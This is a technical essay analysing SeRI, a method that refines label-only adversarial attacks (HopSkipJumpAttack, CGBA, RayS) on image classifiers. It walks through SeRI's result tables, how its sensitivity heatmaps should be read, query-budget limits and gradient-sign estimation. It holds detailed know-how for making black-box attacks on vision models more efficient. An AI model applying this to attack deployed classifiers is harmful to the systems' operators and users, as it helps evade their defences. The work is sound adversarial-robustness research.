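For a small region, a factor of 1.8 shortens the distance if q is more than about 1.4p, and a factor of 0.2 shortens it if q is less than about 0.6p. If q is between these values, the region's noise stays the same. A test can therefore leave the noise in two regions unchanged even if one contributes more than twice as much as the other for the same amount of noise.

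*SeRI* describes its scores as continuous, in contrast to PAR's choice between keeping and deleting. But apart from the rescaling that all weights share, each weight is a product of 1.8s and 0.2s. A region strengthened twice has a factor of 3.24, and one strengthened and then weakened has 0.36. The map gains distinct values as the search goes deeper, and pixels still in the same region have the same weight.

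Weakening also changes a region's noise more than strengthening does. Undoing one weakening takes almost three strengthenings, since 0.2 × 1.8³ is about 1.17. A weakened region is unlikely to be strengthened that often, because SeRI always tests the noisiest region next. If the noise in a region is even, each quarter has half the region's norm. Before rescaling, each quarter of a strengthened region therefore has 0.9 times the region's original norm, and each quarter of a weakened region has 0.1 times.

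The search therefore returns quickly to areas it has strengthened and seldom to areas it has weakened. This reduces a perturbation efficiently, since weakening noise that is already faint gains little. But it makes an early mistake hard to correct. If a large region contains a small sensitive spot surrounded by useless noise, SeRI may weaken the whole region and run out of queries before it can restore the spot.

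### How much the reweighting reduces the perturbation

The experiments test VGG-19 and a vision transformer on ImageNet, and an adversarially trained WideResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny images in 100 classes. They use 1,000 images per model. They compare the base attack alone, the base attack followed by PAR, and the base attack followed by SeRI, all with the same total number of queries. This tests whether using the last fifth of the queries for reweighting works better than continuing the base attack.

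The online summary of *SeRI* gives these l2 norms for VGG-19. Each entry has two numbers, probably a mean followed by a median in brackets, the format Wang and colleagues use in their ADBA tables.

| Base attack and goal | Queries | Base attack alone | With PAR | With SeRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJumpAttack, untargeted | 2,000 | 8.18 (5.29) | 6.65 (3.61) | 6.47 (3.55) |
| HopSkipJumpAttack, untargeted | 10,000 | 3.39 (1.91) | 3.08 (1.82) | 2.85 (1.51) |
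| HopSkipJumpAttack, targeted | 2,000 | 72.3 (66.5) | 53.0 (50.1) | 48.3 (46.5) |
| HopSkipJumpAttack, targeted | 10,000 | 33.7 (20.8) | 20.4 (14.0) | 18.5 (12.3) |
| CGBA, untargeted | 2,000 | 3.91 (2.02) | 2.81 (1.55) | 2.92 (1.39) |
| CGBA, untargeted | 10,000 | 1.19 (0.75) | 1.03 (0.64) | 0.96 (0.54) |
| CGBA, targeted | 2,000 | 77.4 (74.9) | 58.3 (55.1) | 53.0 (50.0) |
| CGBA, targeted | 10,000 | 40.2 (33.1) | 23.1 (15.6) | 21.1 (13.3) |

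SeRI beats the base attack alone in every row, lowering the first number by 16 to 48 per cent. The largest reductions are in targeted attacks with 10,000 queries, probably because those attacks still have a lot of unnecessary background noise from the starting image when SeRI takes over.

SeRI has a smaller advantage over PAR, with a first number 3 to 9 per cent lower in seven of the eight rows. In those rows, PAR achieved 57 to 90 per cent of SeRI's improvement over the base attack. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from removing noise that has little effect, and deleting it patch by patch is nearly enough for that. The finer gradations in SeRI's weights help, but the results are weak evidence that those gradations are accurate.

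The exception is CGBA with 2,000 untargeted queries, where PAR reached 2.81 and SeRI 2.92. SeRI has the lower bracketed number, 1.39 against 1.55 for PAR. If the bracketed numbers are medians, SeRI did better on a typical image but left larger perturbations on some of the difficult ones. A search that starts with quadrants and has only 400 queries may go wrong more often on such images, though the averages are not enough to confirm this.

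In untargeted attacks on the adversarially trained WideResNet with 2,000 queries, the results for HopSkipJumpAttack were 3.26 alone, 2.59 with PAR and 2.08 with SeRI. At 10,000 queries they were much closer, at 1.26, 1.18 and 1.13. PAR's bracketed figure rises from 0.79 at 5,000 queries to 0.83 at 10,000, although a larger budget should make the perturbation smaller. Either the results vary noticeably between runs or the table contains an error, so small differences in the table are unreliable.

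### Why RayS gains so much

With RayS as the base attack, SeRI reduced the norm on the WideResNet from 3.17 to 1.79 at 2,000 queries and from 2.49 to 1.44 at 10,000. Both reductions exceed 40 per cent, but they are weaker evidence of SeRI's ability to find sensitive regions than they seem.

RayS tries to minimize the l-infinity norm, and every entry in its perturbation has the same magnitude. A CIFAR-100 image has 3,072 values, so an l2 norm of 3.17 means each value changes by about 0.057. When SeRI reduces the l2 norm of a RayS perturbation, part of the gain comes from minimizing the l2 norm instead of the l-infinity norm.

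In the four-quadrant example, the first round lowers the l2 norm of the whole perturbation at the decision boundary from 4 to 3.38, but raises the norm of the noise in the top left from 2 to 2.43. If the noise is spread evenly within that quadrant, the largest change to any single number grows by 22 per cent, so an attacker with an l-infinity limit would reject the step.

The results for HopSkipJumpAttack on the same network support this explanation. That attack was already minimizing the l2 norm in these experiments, so with more queries it removed more of the unnecessary noise itself, and SeRI's gain over it fell from 36 per cent at 2,000 queries to 10 per cent at 10,000. The gain over RayS stayed above 40 per cent at both budgets, because more queries improve the signs in a RayS perturbation but leave the noise equally strong at every pixel.

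### What the heatmaps plot

*SeRI* presents its heatmaps as precise pictures of the sensitive regions. According to the online summary, the bright areas gather on the main object over successive rounds, for example on an eagle's head, while the background fades. Gains are smaller for cluttered scenes and images dominated by texture, where no region stands out. The method also assumes that the classifier always gives the same label to the same input, so a defence that adds random noise to each query can make the wrong candidate win a comparison.

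Neither the abstract nor the summary specifies whether the heatmaps plot the weights S or the reweighted perturbation S∘d, and the two can differ a lot. For the two-pixel classifier with u = (3, 4) and a base perturbation of (1, 4), the best reweighted perturbation of the same length is about (2.47, 3.30), so the weights are about 2.47 and 0.82. A map of S is therefore brighter at the first pixel, where the base attack had put too little noise, while a map of S∘d is brighter at the second, where the noise is still strongest.

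With RayS or ADBA as the base attack, the base noise has the same size everywhere, so maps of S and S∘d would look alike. With HopSkipJumpAttack or CGBA, a map of S∘d also includes the base attack's own noise pattern. If that attack had already concentrated its noise on the eagle's head, the head would be bright before SeRI made any queries. A map of S would start as a uniform grey, and every difference in it would come from SeRI's comparisons.

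## What a high or low weight on the map means

*SeRI* describes its scores as capturing the "true importance" of each part of the image. The scores are easier to interpret if we first assume that the search finds the exact weights that minimize the boundary distance, although a real run only approximates them. On a flat boundary, these weights have a simple formula. The derivation below does not come from a published paper and uses only the linear distance formula, m|v|/(u·v), where m is the margin and u is the gradient, which points in the direction in which the margin falls fastest.

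### The best weights on a flat boundary

Let d_b be the part of the base perturbation inside region b, u_b the matching part of the gradient, and s_b the region's weight. The reweighted perturbation lowers the margin at a rate equal to the sum of s_b(u_b·d_b) over all regions. The perturbation's length is fixed, so the boundary distance is shortest when this sum is largest.

After reweighting, the noise in region b has length t_b = s_b|d_b|. Written with these lengths, the sum to maximize is

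Σ t_b × (u_b·d_b)/|d_b|,

and the fixed total length means that the squares of the t_b add up to a constant. Such a sum is largest when each t_b is proportional to the number that multiplies it, for the same reason that the shortest path to a flat boundary runs along u. If u_b·d_b is negative, the noise in that region raises the margin. Weights cannot be negative, so the best one available there is zero. Dividing t_b by |d_b| then gives the weight:

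s_b ∝ max(0, u_b·d_b) / |d_b|²,

where ∝ means "is proportional to".

The product u_b·d_b equals |u_b| times |d_b| times the cosine of the angle between them. Call this cosine the fit. It is 1 if the noise in the region points exactly along the gradient, 0 if it is perpendicular to it, and −1 if it points the opposite way. Wherever the fit is positive,

s_b ∝ |u_b| × fit / |d_b|.

A region can therefore get a high weight because the classifier is very sensitive there, because the base attack happened to find a good pattern for it, or because the base attack left little noise in it. The weight alone does not show which. Suppose two regions carry equal noise. The first has a gradient of length 5 and a fit of 0.1, and the second has a gradient of length 1 and a fit of 0.8. The second gets the higher weight, by 0.8 to 0.5, even though the classifier is five times as sensitive in the first.

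The lowest positive weights go to regions with heavy noise that does little to lower the margin. When designing PAR, Shi and colleagues similarly argued that an attack should ideally start by compressing noise where it is strong and the model is insensitive to it.

### A sensitive pixel with a weight of zero

If every region is a single pixel (treating each pixel as one number), the fit can only be 1 or −1, except at pixels where the gradient or the noise is zero. The formula then gives s_i ∝ u_i/d_i where the base perturbation has the right sign, and s_i = 0 where the sign is wrong. Multiplying by d_i cancels the division, so the reweighted perturbation S∘d is proportional to the gradient at every pixel with the right sign, and zero at the others.

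In a four-pixel example, the gradient is u = (4, 4, 2, 0), the margin is m = 10 and the base perturbation is d = (1, −1, 1, 1). The first two pixels contribute 4 and −4 to u·d, which cancel, and the third contributes 2. The boundary distance along d is therefore 10 × 2/2 = 10. The best reweighted perturbation is proportional to (4, 0, 2, 0) and shortens the distance to 10 × √20/20, or about 2.24. The true minimum, reached along u, is 10/6, or about 1.67.

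| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Best weight if d = (1, −1, 1, 1) | 1.79 | 0 | 0.89 | 0 |
| Best weight if d = (−1, 1, 1, 1) | 0 | 1.79 | 0.89 | 0 |
| Best weight if d = (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1.33 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0 |

The second pixel matters as much as the first, but its weight is zero because the base attack darkened it when it should have brightened it. The fourth pixel also has a weight of zero, but because the classifier is insensitive to it. The map does not distinguish the two cases. Reversing the sign of the noise on the second pixel would distinguish them, but SeRI cannot reverse the sign.

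Correcting the second pixel's sign also lowers the first pixel's weight from 1.79 to 1.33, though nothing about the first pixel has changed. The total length is fixed, so a weight only measures a region relative to the rest of the same map. A weight of 1.5 on one image and 1.2 on another does not mean the classifier is more sensitive to the first image.

With ideal single-pixel weights, S∘d shows sensitivity better than S does, because it matches the gradient wherever the sign is right. S also depends on how much noise the base attack left at each pixel, so it is better read as a record of what the reweighting changed.

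The map can miss pixels even when the boundary distance falls a lot. If the pixels with the wrong sign account for half of the gradient's squared length, the ideal weights still bring the distance down to √2, or about 1.41, times the minimum. The attack would look successful even though the map omitted half of the sensitivity, measured this way.

Wrong signs are probably common in perturbations that work. Liu and colleagues cite results from SignHunter, a score-based attack, in which correct signs for the top 20 to 30 per cent of gradient entries were enough for success rates above 70 per cent on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. If the signs of the remaining entries were random, 35 to 40 per cent of all entries would have the wrong sign, and an ideal map would give each of them zero weight.

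The errors may fall mostly on entries that matter less. *Bias in Zeroth-Order Normal Estimation for Decision-Based Attacks* reports that when queries are limited, attacks that estimate directions from small random steps are reliable for a small set of important pixels, while chance dominates at most of the others. A map built from such an attack is therefore least likely to miss the most sensitive pixels. Mid-range weights are much less reliable, since the weight of a moderately sensitive pixel may well have the wrong sign.

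### Cancellation inside a region

SeRI can rarely use regions of one pixel, and in a larger region, errors in the base perturbation can hide sensitivity even where the perturbation is partly right. Suppose a region has two pixels with gradient (4, 4) and base noise (1, −1). Their contributions are 4 and −4, so u_b·d_b is zero and the region gets a weight of zero, although both pixels are highly sensitive. Splitting the region would reveal the first pixel's sensitivity, since its noise has the right sign, but the second pixel would still have a weight of zero.

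The result is also zero when the gradient alternates and the base noise is smooth, as with gradient (4, −4) and noise (1, 1). The result depends on whether the two patterns agree, and partial agreement over many pixels adds little. If all the pixels in a region are equally sensitive and equally noisy, and 60 per cent of them have the right sign, the 40 per cent with the wrong sign cancel two thirds of the benefit. The fit is then 0.2, so the region looks as bright as one that is a fifth as sensitive but has every sign right.

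Liu and colleagues describe the same effect in RayS and ADBA, which flip the sign of all the noise in a block and keep the flip if it shortens the boundary distance. If flipping would help some pixels in a block and harm others, the gains and losses offset each other, and the comparison gives the attack little information. They call this gain cancellation. They also used full access to the models to measure how often the gradient's sign changes between adjacent entries. Among the largest 2 per cent of entries, runs of the same sign averaged about one entry in convolutional networks and about two in vision transformers, so even a small square is likely to contain both signs where sensitivity is highest.

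The data show some agreement between the signs of neighbouring gradient entries when all entries are included, and the theory assumes that the sign is constant within blocks. A smooth base perturbation can therefore fit the gradient's broad pattern but fit its strongest entries badly.

To remedy this, they draw blocks along stretches where the starting direction has a constant sign, instead of cutting the image at fixed midpoints. On a vision transformer with 300 queries, their attack succeeded on 74.5 per cent of ImageNet images with this change and 63.5 per cent without it. The gap was at most 2.5 points with 80 queries or fewer, and half a point with 10,000. This suggests that the shape of the regions matters most at moderate query budgets, though the experiment does not separate cancellation from other effects of redrawing the blocks.

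Cancellation is hard to undo because SeRI's regions are fixed squares and it seldom returns to one it has weakened. Suppose the four quadrants start with equal, evenly spread noise and SeRI weakens one because of cancellation. The noise in each quarter of that quadrant then has a tenth of the norm of the noise in an untouched quadrant. If every test in the other three quadrants leaves the noise unchanged, SeRI has to test 255 regions there before it returns to the weakened quarters: 3 quadrants, 12 quarters, 48 smaller squares and 192 still smaller ones. Each test takes at least two queries, so SeRI needs at least 510, more than the 400 it gets from a total budget of 2,000. If it strengthens some of those regions, it takes even longer to return.

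### Reading hot and cold regions

A hot region is stronger evidence of sensitivity than a cold region is of insensitivity. A region's ideal weight is positive only if u_b·d_b is positive, which means the noise in that region helps to change the label. In a map of S∘d, the noise left in a region is proportional to |u_b| times the fit. Because the fit cannot exceed 1, the map gives a lower limit on each region's sensitivity, on a scale common to the whole image.

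A high weight is good evidence that the classifier is sensitive to the particular pattern of brightening and darkening that the base attack chose for that region. It isn't evidence that the region is among the most sensitive in the image, because the classifier might be more sensitive to a different pattern in any of the low-weight regions.

A low weight is only weak evidence that the classifier is insensitive to that region. The gradient may be small there, the noise may have the wrong signs, or gains and losses may cancel. In an actual run, SeRI may also have weakened the region early and not revisited it. In a map of S, a region with a large gradient and a good fit can have a low weight if the base attack had already given it more noise than it should have.

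If a region gets low weight with two or more base perturbations that have different patterns, there is stronger evidence that the classifier is insensitive to it, because noise with the wrong sign in one perturbation may have the right sign in another. For a single pixel on a flat boundary, one perturbation that brightens it and one that darkens it would be enough. A region of many pixels has far more possible patterns, so two perturbations can easily miss all the ones that affect the classifier.

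### Changing the base attack, the start or the target

In the code for *SeRI*, the user chooses the base attack and whether it is targeted. Either choice can change the map for the same image and classifier.

The base attack's starting direction can also affect the map. On ResNet-50, Liu and colleagues measured the average l2 distance to the boundary along several kinds of starting direction. The distance was 49.4 for Gaussian noise, 55.2 for the direction towards a random image of another class, and 28.9 for noise whose strength at each spatial frequency matches that of ordinary photographs. On a flat boundary, the distance is inversely proportional to the direction's fit to the gradient over the whole image, so the shaped noise fits roughly 1.7 times as well as Gaussian noise. A map based on the shaped noise should have fewer false zeros, at least if SeRI starts before the base attack has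 improved the direction much.

A longer base attack corrects some of the early errors, but its result can still depend on where it started. *CGBA* (Reza, Rahmati and colleagues, 2023) starts its attack from a random direction or, in the targeted case, from a randomly chosen image of the target class. Each step of its semicircular search combines the current direction with an estimate of the direction perpendicular to the boundary, so part of the starting image can remain after many steps. The targeted attack improved considerably when it started from whichever of a few target-class images had the shortest boundary distance, so different starts do not all lead to the same perturbation within the query budget.

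Changing the target class changes the gradient, because the margin is the difference between two classes' scores and u depends on both. Liu and colleagues derive this for a linear classifier, where u is the weight vector of the target class minus that of the original class.

Suppose a classifier scores three classes from two pixels. The "cat" score rises by 3 for each unit of either pixel, the "dog" score by 3 for each unit of the second pixel only, and the "bus" score by 3 for each unit of the first pixel only. Darkening the first pixel moves the classifier from "cat" toward "dog", because it lowers the "cat" score and leaves the "dog" score unchanged. Darkening the second pixel lowers both scores equally, so the gap between them doesn't change. The gradient of the "dog" score minus the "cat" score is therefore (−3, 0), and the gradient of the "bus" score minus the "cat" score is (0, −3).

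With base noise of the right sign, a map with "dog" as the target gives a high weight only to the first pixel, and a map with "bus" as the target gives one only to the second. Both maps are correct. A low weight on the "dog" map means that changing the pixel does not help to separate "cat" from "dog", even though the "cat" score depends equally on both pixels. *Don't Waste the Noise* (Shirian and Vadaei, 2026) guides an attack with a common kind of gradient map, which uses the gradient of the original class's score alone. For this classifier, such a map would show the two pixels as equally sensitive.

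In an untargeted attack, the search determines the rival class. If "dog" and "bus" are about equally close, two random starts can end at different boundaries and produce opposite maps. The label of the final adversarial image identifies the rival class, so anyone who publishes an untargeted map can at least report that label with it.

### Curved boundaries

When the boundary is curved, the gradient at the original image no longer determines the best weights. If each region is a single pixel, a similar rule still holds with the gradient taken at the point where the reweighted ray crosses the boundary. The best weights make S∘d proportional to that gradient at pixels where the sign of the base perturbation allows it, and zero at all other pixels.

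The gradient at the original image can be very different from the gradient where the label changes. Let the margin be 10 − 2.5ab, where a and b are the changes to two pixels. At the original image, changing either pixel alone has no effect on the margin, so the gradient is (0, 0). Along d = (1, 1), the label changes when both pixels have moved by 2. The best weights there are 1 and 1, and the gradient at the crossing is (−5, −5). A gradient map of the original image would be blank, while the sensitivity map would show two equally important pixels. Both maps are correct because they describe the classifier at different points.

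The difference should matter most in targeted attacks. Reza and colleagues report that boundaries mostly have low curvature in untargeted attacks but often higher curvature in targeted ones. Targeted perturbations are also longer. In the VGG-19 results for *SeRI* with 10,000 queries, they are about 6 to 22 times as long as untargeted ones, depending on the base attack. A targeted map may therefore describe how the classifier behaves around a visibly altered image, far from the photograph beneath the heatmap.

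High curvature can also make the region of the target class so narrow that a ray in a slightly different direction misses it. Reza and colleagues raise this as a problem for attacks that search along a single line. In SeRI, both the weakened and the strengthened copy could miss the target class. SeRI would then leave the noise in that image region unchanged, and an intermediate weight would reflect two failed tests instead of intermediate sensitivity.

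### Limits on pixel values

The linear formula also ignores that pixel values must stay between 0 and 1. Liu and colleagues clip every candidate image to this range before querying it, so any noise that would push a pixel past the limit has no effect.

For a classifier with margin 2 and gradient (4, 4), the shortest path to the boundary brightens both pixels by 0.25 if pixel values have no limits. But if the first pixel starts at 0.9, it can rise by only 0.1, and the second, if it has enough room, must rise by 0.4 to reach the boundary. With base noise of (1, 1), the best weights are then about 0.34 and 1.37. The second pixel looks four times as important as the first, though the classifier is equally sensitive to both. White feathers or snow could get low weights for this reason if only brightening them would help to change the label, and so could deep shadows if only darkening them would.

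This should matter little for most pixels in an untargeted attack. With CGBA and 10,000 queries, the untargeted perturbations in *SeRI* were equivalent to changing every entry of the image by about 0.0025. The targeted ones were equivalent to about 0.054 per entry, and reweighting raises the changes in hot regions well above that.

Shirian and Vadaei studied tighter limits, with full access to the models. They gave each attack a fixed total amount of change to spend across the image and capped the change at each location, with caps averaging 12/255. Across ten combinations of model and dataset, all using models trained to resist attacks, standard gradient-based attacks put only about 11 per cent of their noise in the 10 per cent of locations with the largest gradients. So even an attacker who can compute gradients may produce noise whose strength at each location is barely related to the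 size of the gradient there. The caps may be only part of the reason, since the experiments do not isolate their effect.

Adding a reward for putting noise where the gradient was large raised the share of noise in those locations to between 19 and 30 per cent, and raised success rates by 2.5 to 17.7 percentage points. Part of the improvement came from distributing the noise unevenly, and the rest came from using the gradient. Judging a sensitivity map by how much it helps an attack therefore calls for caution, because some of the help may come from concentrating the noise, regardless of where.

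## How much detail a query budget can support

The formulas in the previous section assume the best possible weights. A real search must approximate them from a limited number of labels, which restricts how small the regions can be and how finely their scores can vary. At the budgets used in the *SeRI* experiments, most "per-pixel" scores cover many pixels and take one of a few values.

### How many regions SeRI can afford

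With a total budget of 10,000 queries, SeRI gets a fifth, or 2,000. Each round takes about four queries, the average that Wang and colleagues give for telling two directions apart, so SeRI can run about 500 rounds. The search starts with one region, and each round replaces one region with four, so 500 rounds produce 1 + 3 × 500 = 1,501 regions. A 224-by-224 image has 50,176 pixels, so each region averages about 33 pixels, roughly a 6-by-6 square.

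The effective resolution is coarser. SeRI tests a region before splitting it into quarters, so the four quarters start with the same weight and keep it until SeRI tests one of them. Each round can give at most one area a different weight from its surroundings. After 500 rounds, the map has at most 500 areas with their own weights, averaging at least 100 pixels each.

| Total budget | Queries for the map | Rounds | Regions | Pixels per region | Pixels per separately weighted area |
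|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 200 | 50 | 151 | 332 | 1,004 |
| 2,000 | 400 | 100 | 301 | 167 | 502 |
| 5,000 | 1,000 | 250 | 751 | 67 | 201 |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 500 | 1,501 | 33 | 100 |

The top row matches the example command in the *SeRI* code.

These are averages, and SeRI divides the image more finely where the noise stays strong. If the noise is even and no test changes it, the search works through the image level by level. Testing every square down to 14 by 14 pixels takes 341 rounds, and the remaining 159 cover less than a sixth of the 1,024 squares of 7 by 7 pixels.

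Splitting the image into one region per pixel would take about 16,700 rounds, or 67,000 queries for the map alone. Even then, most pixels would share the weight of the small square that SeRI last tested. Testing every pixel separately as well would take about 268,000 queries.

The number of possible weights is also small. Apart from the shared rescaling, a region's weight after L tests is 0.2^a × 1.8^b, where a is the number of weakenings, b is the number of strengthenings, and a + b is at most L. This gives

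(L + 1)(L + 2)/2

different values, up to a common scale. A 7 by 7 square can go through five useful tests, one for itself and one for each larger square around it, because testing the whole image reveals nothing. Its weight can therefore take 21 values. The highest five are 18.9, 10.5, 5.8, 3.2 and 2.1 times the weight of a region that SeRI never changed, so the scale has its widest gaps where the map is brightest.

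### One bit per answer

A different search procedure could use its queries better, but the information from each query would still be limited. In an untargeted attack, a query shows only whether the label has changed. This provides at most one bit of information, and a full bit only if both outcomes are equally likely. If the label has a 10 per cent chance of changing, the query provides about 0.47 bits on average.

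N yes-or-no answers have at most 2^N possible combinations, so a fixed procedure with N queries can produce at most 2^N different maps. For an image with 50,176 pixels, there are 2^50,176 possible maps that mark each pixel only as hot or cold. Any method that can produce all of them needs at least 50,176 queries.

SeRI gets less than one bit per query. Each round has three possible outcomes, and the base perturbation and earlier outcomes determine the next region. From a given base perturbation, 500 rounds can therefore produce at most 3^500 maps, equivalent to 792 bits, or one bit for every 63 pixels. The base attack's 8,000 queries also shape a map of S∘d and can give it pixel-scale texture. But all 10,000 answers together provide at most one bit for every five pixels.

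A finer map has to rely on assumptions about how sensitivity varies across the image. SeRI's use of squares, for example, assumes that neighbouring pixels should have the same weight until a test separates them.

### Getting more from a class name

Each label from a 1,000-class classifier could in principle carry almost ten bits. In *Forward Learning for Gradient-based Black-box Saliency Map Generation*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024) suggest a way to use more than one of those bits. They estimate gradients by adding random noise to many copies of an image, multiplying each copy's noise by the score it received, and averaging the products. For models that return no score, they propose two replacements, "nearest path distance" and "semantic distance". WordNet, the dictionary from which ImageNet takes its classes, arranges nouns in a hierarchy, so a path distance can count the links between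 the original class and the returned one. A change from "tiger cat" to another kind of cat would count for less than a change to "bus".

The WordNet distance between the returned label and the original label probably adds little information close to the original image. Most probes there return the original label, so the distance is zero, and the others usually return one of a few rivals. WordNet distance also reflects how people classify things. For an image of a cat, a network's boundary with "bus" can be nearer than its boundary with another kind of cat. Even at ten bits per query, 2,000 queries would supply less than half a bit per pixel.

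### Estimating the normal from random probes

HopSkipJumpAttack estimates a value for every pixel more directly. It finds a point on the decision boundary, adds many small random probes to it, one at a time, and queries each result. It then averages the probes, reversing the sign of those that failed to change the label. The average approximates the direction perpendicular to the boundary, which is the direction of the gradient u when the boundary is flat.

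A short calculation shows how accurate this can be. Suppose that the boundary is flat, the starting point lies exactly on it, and each of B probes has n independent random entries with mean 0 and variance 1. Split each probe into its component z along the normal and its components in the other n − 1 directions. The label depends only on the sign of z. After the sign reversals, the component along the normal is the absolute value of z, which averages √(2/π), or about 0.80. The other components average to zero, but with a finite number of probes each retains a random error with variance 1/B. The averaged vector therefore has a useful part of length 0.80 and an error with a squared length of about n/B. Since 0.80² is 0.64, the expected cosine with the true normal is about

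0.80 / √(0.64 + n/B).

| Probes, for n = 150,528 | Expected cosine |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 0.06 |
| 10,000 | 0.20 |
| 78,000 | 0.50 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.90 |

Chen and colleagues use 100√t probes at step t. *GeoDA* (Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2020) tested HopSkipJumpAttack on a ResNet-50, where it took 42 steps with 20,000 queries. The last step would have had about 650 probes, enough for a cosine of only 0.05. The attack still reduced the median l2 norm from 14.56 at 1,000 queries to 1.85 at 20,000. Each step only has to be slightly better than chance, because the useful parts add up over many steps while the errors partly cancel.

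Real boundaries curve, which makes the estimate worse by distorting the labels of longer probes. Chen and colleagues prove that the estimate's expected direction approaches the true normal as the probes shrink. But binary search leaves the starting point slightly off the boundary, and probes much smaller than that gap all return the same label. Rahmati and colleagues illustrate both problems with 1,000 queries around one boundary point. None of the images regained the original label when the noise was very weak or very strong. Only intermediate noise produced a mixture of labels from which to estimate a direction.

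The best way to divide the queries also depends on whether the goal is a map or a small perturbation. On a flat boundary, a single large batch gives the best estimate of the normal at one point. But Rahmati and colleagues found that using all the queries on one estimate was the worst way to reduce the perturbation, because the attack could not then correct for curvature. Their attack increases the batch size by a factor of about 1.4 at each step.

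### Which pixels get reliable guidance

The same calculation applies to single entries of the estimate. With B probes, the estimate of an entry w_i of the unit normal is 0.80w_i plus a random error with standard deviation 1/√B. If all 150,528 entries had the same size, each would be about 0.0026. With 1,000 probes, 0.80w_i would then have a size of about 0.002 and the typical error would be 0.032, so the estimate would have the right sign only 53 per cent of the time. With 10,000 probes, it would have the right sign 58 per cent of the time.

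With 1,000 probes, the estimated sign is correct about 90 per cent of the time for an entry 20 times the root-mean-square size. But the squares of all the entries add up to 1, so at most 376 of the 150,528 can be that large. This fits the earlier finding in *Bias in Zeroth-Order Normal Estimation for Decision-Based Attacks* (ICML 2026) that few pixels get reliable guidance. As a result, unneeded noise often stays on the other pixels.

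Sensitivity-Aware Rescaling uses the size of the current perturbation as a guide to which pixels are important. The attacker already knows this size, so finding those pixels takes no queries. The method gives smaller and less visible perturbations for the same query budget.

After a single batch, the size of an entry is a poor guide to the classifier's sensitivity to that pixel, because estimation error also contributes to it. With 1,000 probes, a pixel to which the classifier is completely insensitive would receive an entry averaging about 12 times the size of the part of a typical entry that reflects real sensitivity. Size becomes more informative over many steps, as the parts that reflect sensitivity accumulate. Rescaling then increases the contrast between pixels without adding evidence about any one of them. A query can confirm that the rescaled perturbation still changes the label,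 but not that each pixel's share of the perturbation matches the classifier's sensitivity to it.

### What smoothness assumptions add

Reducing the number of unknowns can improve the estimate. Rahmati and colleagues restricted the probes to low-frequency patterns, which vary gradually across the image. On the ResNet-50, this lowered the median l2 norm from 11.76 to 8.16 at 1,000 queries and from 3.35 to 2.51 at 5,000, but only slightly at 20,000, from 1.06 to 1.01.

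The cosine formula suggests why the benefit shrinks. Suppose the smooth patterns have 3,000 dimensions and the normal's closest match among them has a cosine of 0.5 with it. With 1,000 probes, the smooth estimate has an expected cosine of 0.21, compared with 0.06 for unrestricted probes. However, the smooth estimate's cosine can never exceed 0.5, because smooth patterns cannot represent the rest of the normal. A map made this way is smooth however the classifier behaves, so its lack of fine detail is not evidence that the classifier ignores fine detail.

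By the same formula, 2,000 random probes, a typical budget for a map, that vary the strength of the base perturbation in 1,501 SeRI regions would give an estimate with an expected cosine of 0.68 with the best direction those regions allow. The same number of unrestricted probes would give an expected cosine of 0.09 with the full normal. A few thousand labels can thus give a fair map of about a thousand regions if the boundary is nearly flat, but the map still depends on the base perturbation and can miss sensitivity that cancels within a region.

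Zhang and colleagues face the same problem even with scores. They warn that random error in estimates for large images can lead to "vastly inconsistent attribution conclusions". They reduce this error by adding noise to one randomly placed block at a time instead of the whole image, which they prove lowers the variance at every pixel. The proof assumes that each pixel receives noise equally often under both methods, so if a block covers a tenth of the image, the block method needs ten times as many queries. For a score that changes linearly with the image, the block method has no advantage when both methods use the same total number of queries.

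Shi and colleagues tested whether smaller patches help PAR. They began with patches of 56 by 56 pixels and passed the remaining noise to the Boundary Attack, with a limit of 1,000 queries in total.

| Model | Smallest patch | Average queries used by PAR | Median l2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16, a small vision transformer | 28 × 28 | 50 | 9.67 |
| ViT-S/16 | 14 × 14 | 121 | 9.17 |
| ViT-S/16 | 7 × 7 | 247 | 8.62 |
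| ViT-S/16 | 1 × 1 | 831 | 8.97 |
| VGG-19 | 7 × 7 | 203 | 4.34 |
| VGG-19 | 1 × 1 | 812 | 4.95 |

Refining the patches from 28 by 28 to 7 by 7 pixels helped the transformer, but refining them to single pixels gave a worse result. Shi and colleagues attribute this to each successful query then removing only one pixel's noise. The single-pixel search also left the Boundary Attack about 170 queries instead of 750. A search that started with small patches, at 7 by 7, and continued to single pixels did much worse, with a median of 24.93.

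The result shows that fine detail is a bad use of queries for an attacker with a budget of 1,000. It does not show that sensitivity is uniform within a 7 by 7 patch, because the single-pixel search made only 584 more queries than the coarser one, enough to test about 1 per cent of the image's pixels.

### How well label-only searches recover gradient signs

RayS and ADBA use only directions whose entries are all +1 or −1, so they look for less than the full normal. On a flat boundary, the best such direction matches the sign of the gradient at every entry. *Gradient Structure Estimation under Label-Only Oracles via Spectral Sensitivity* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a revision of an earlier paper on attacks that need few queries, derives theorems about how closely such searches approach that best direction.

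One theorem concerns pure guessing. An attacker who draws m random sign vectors has a probability of at least 1 − δ of finding one whose cosine with the gradient is at least ζ, provided that

m ≥ ln(1/δ) × e^(Cnζ²),

where C is a constant of at least 1. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, n is 3,072. With C = 1, an even chance of reaching a cosine of 0.1 requires about 1.5 × 10^13 draws. (The paper prints this as 1.5^13, which would be only about 195.)

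The bound is very conservative. For a gradient spread over many entries, the cosine of a random sign vector roughly follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1/√n, so about 46 million draws would be enough. Guessing is still a poor strategy, because the formula for random probes gives an expected cosine of 0.1 after averaging the results of just 49 probes at the boundary.

The simplest version of RayS flips one entry at a time and keeps each flip that shortens the boundary distance. If the boundary were flat and the attacker could measure distances precisely enough, one pass over the 3,072 entries would get every sign right. A full-size ImageNet image would need 150,528 such comparisons, and the information limit rules out recovering that many independent signs with fewer yes-or-no answers.

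Practical versions flip whole blocks to save queries. For these, Liu and colleagues prove that the number of correct signs minus the number of wrong ones is at least

(sum of the absolute gradient entries / largest absolute entry) × (1 − ϖ),

where ϖ is the total relative error from choosing blocks that were not the best available. Cancellation within blocks can contribute to this error, and labels alone do not reveal its size. Even if ϖ is zero, the guarantee is strong only when the gradient entries have similar sizes. If the average entry is 1 per cent of the largest, the theorem guarantees only 50.5 per cent correct signs.

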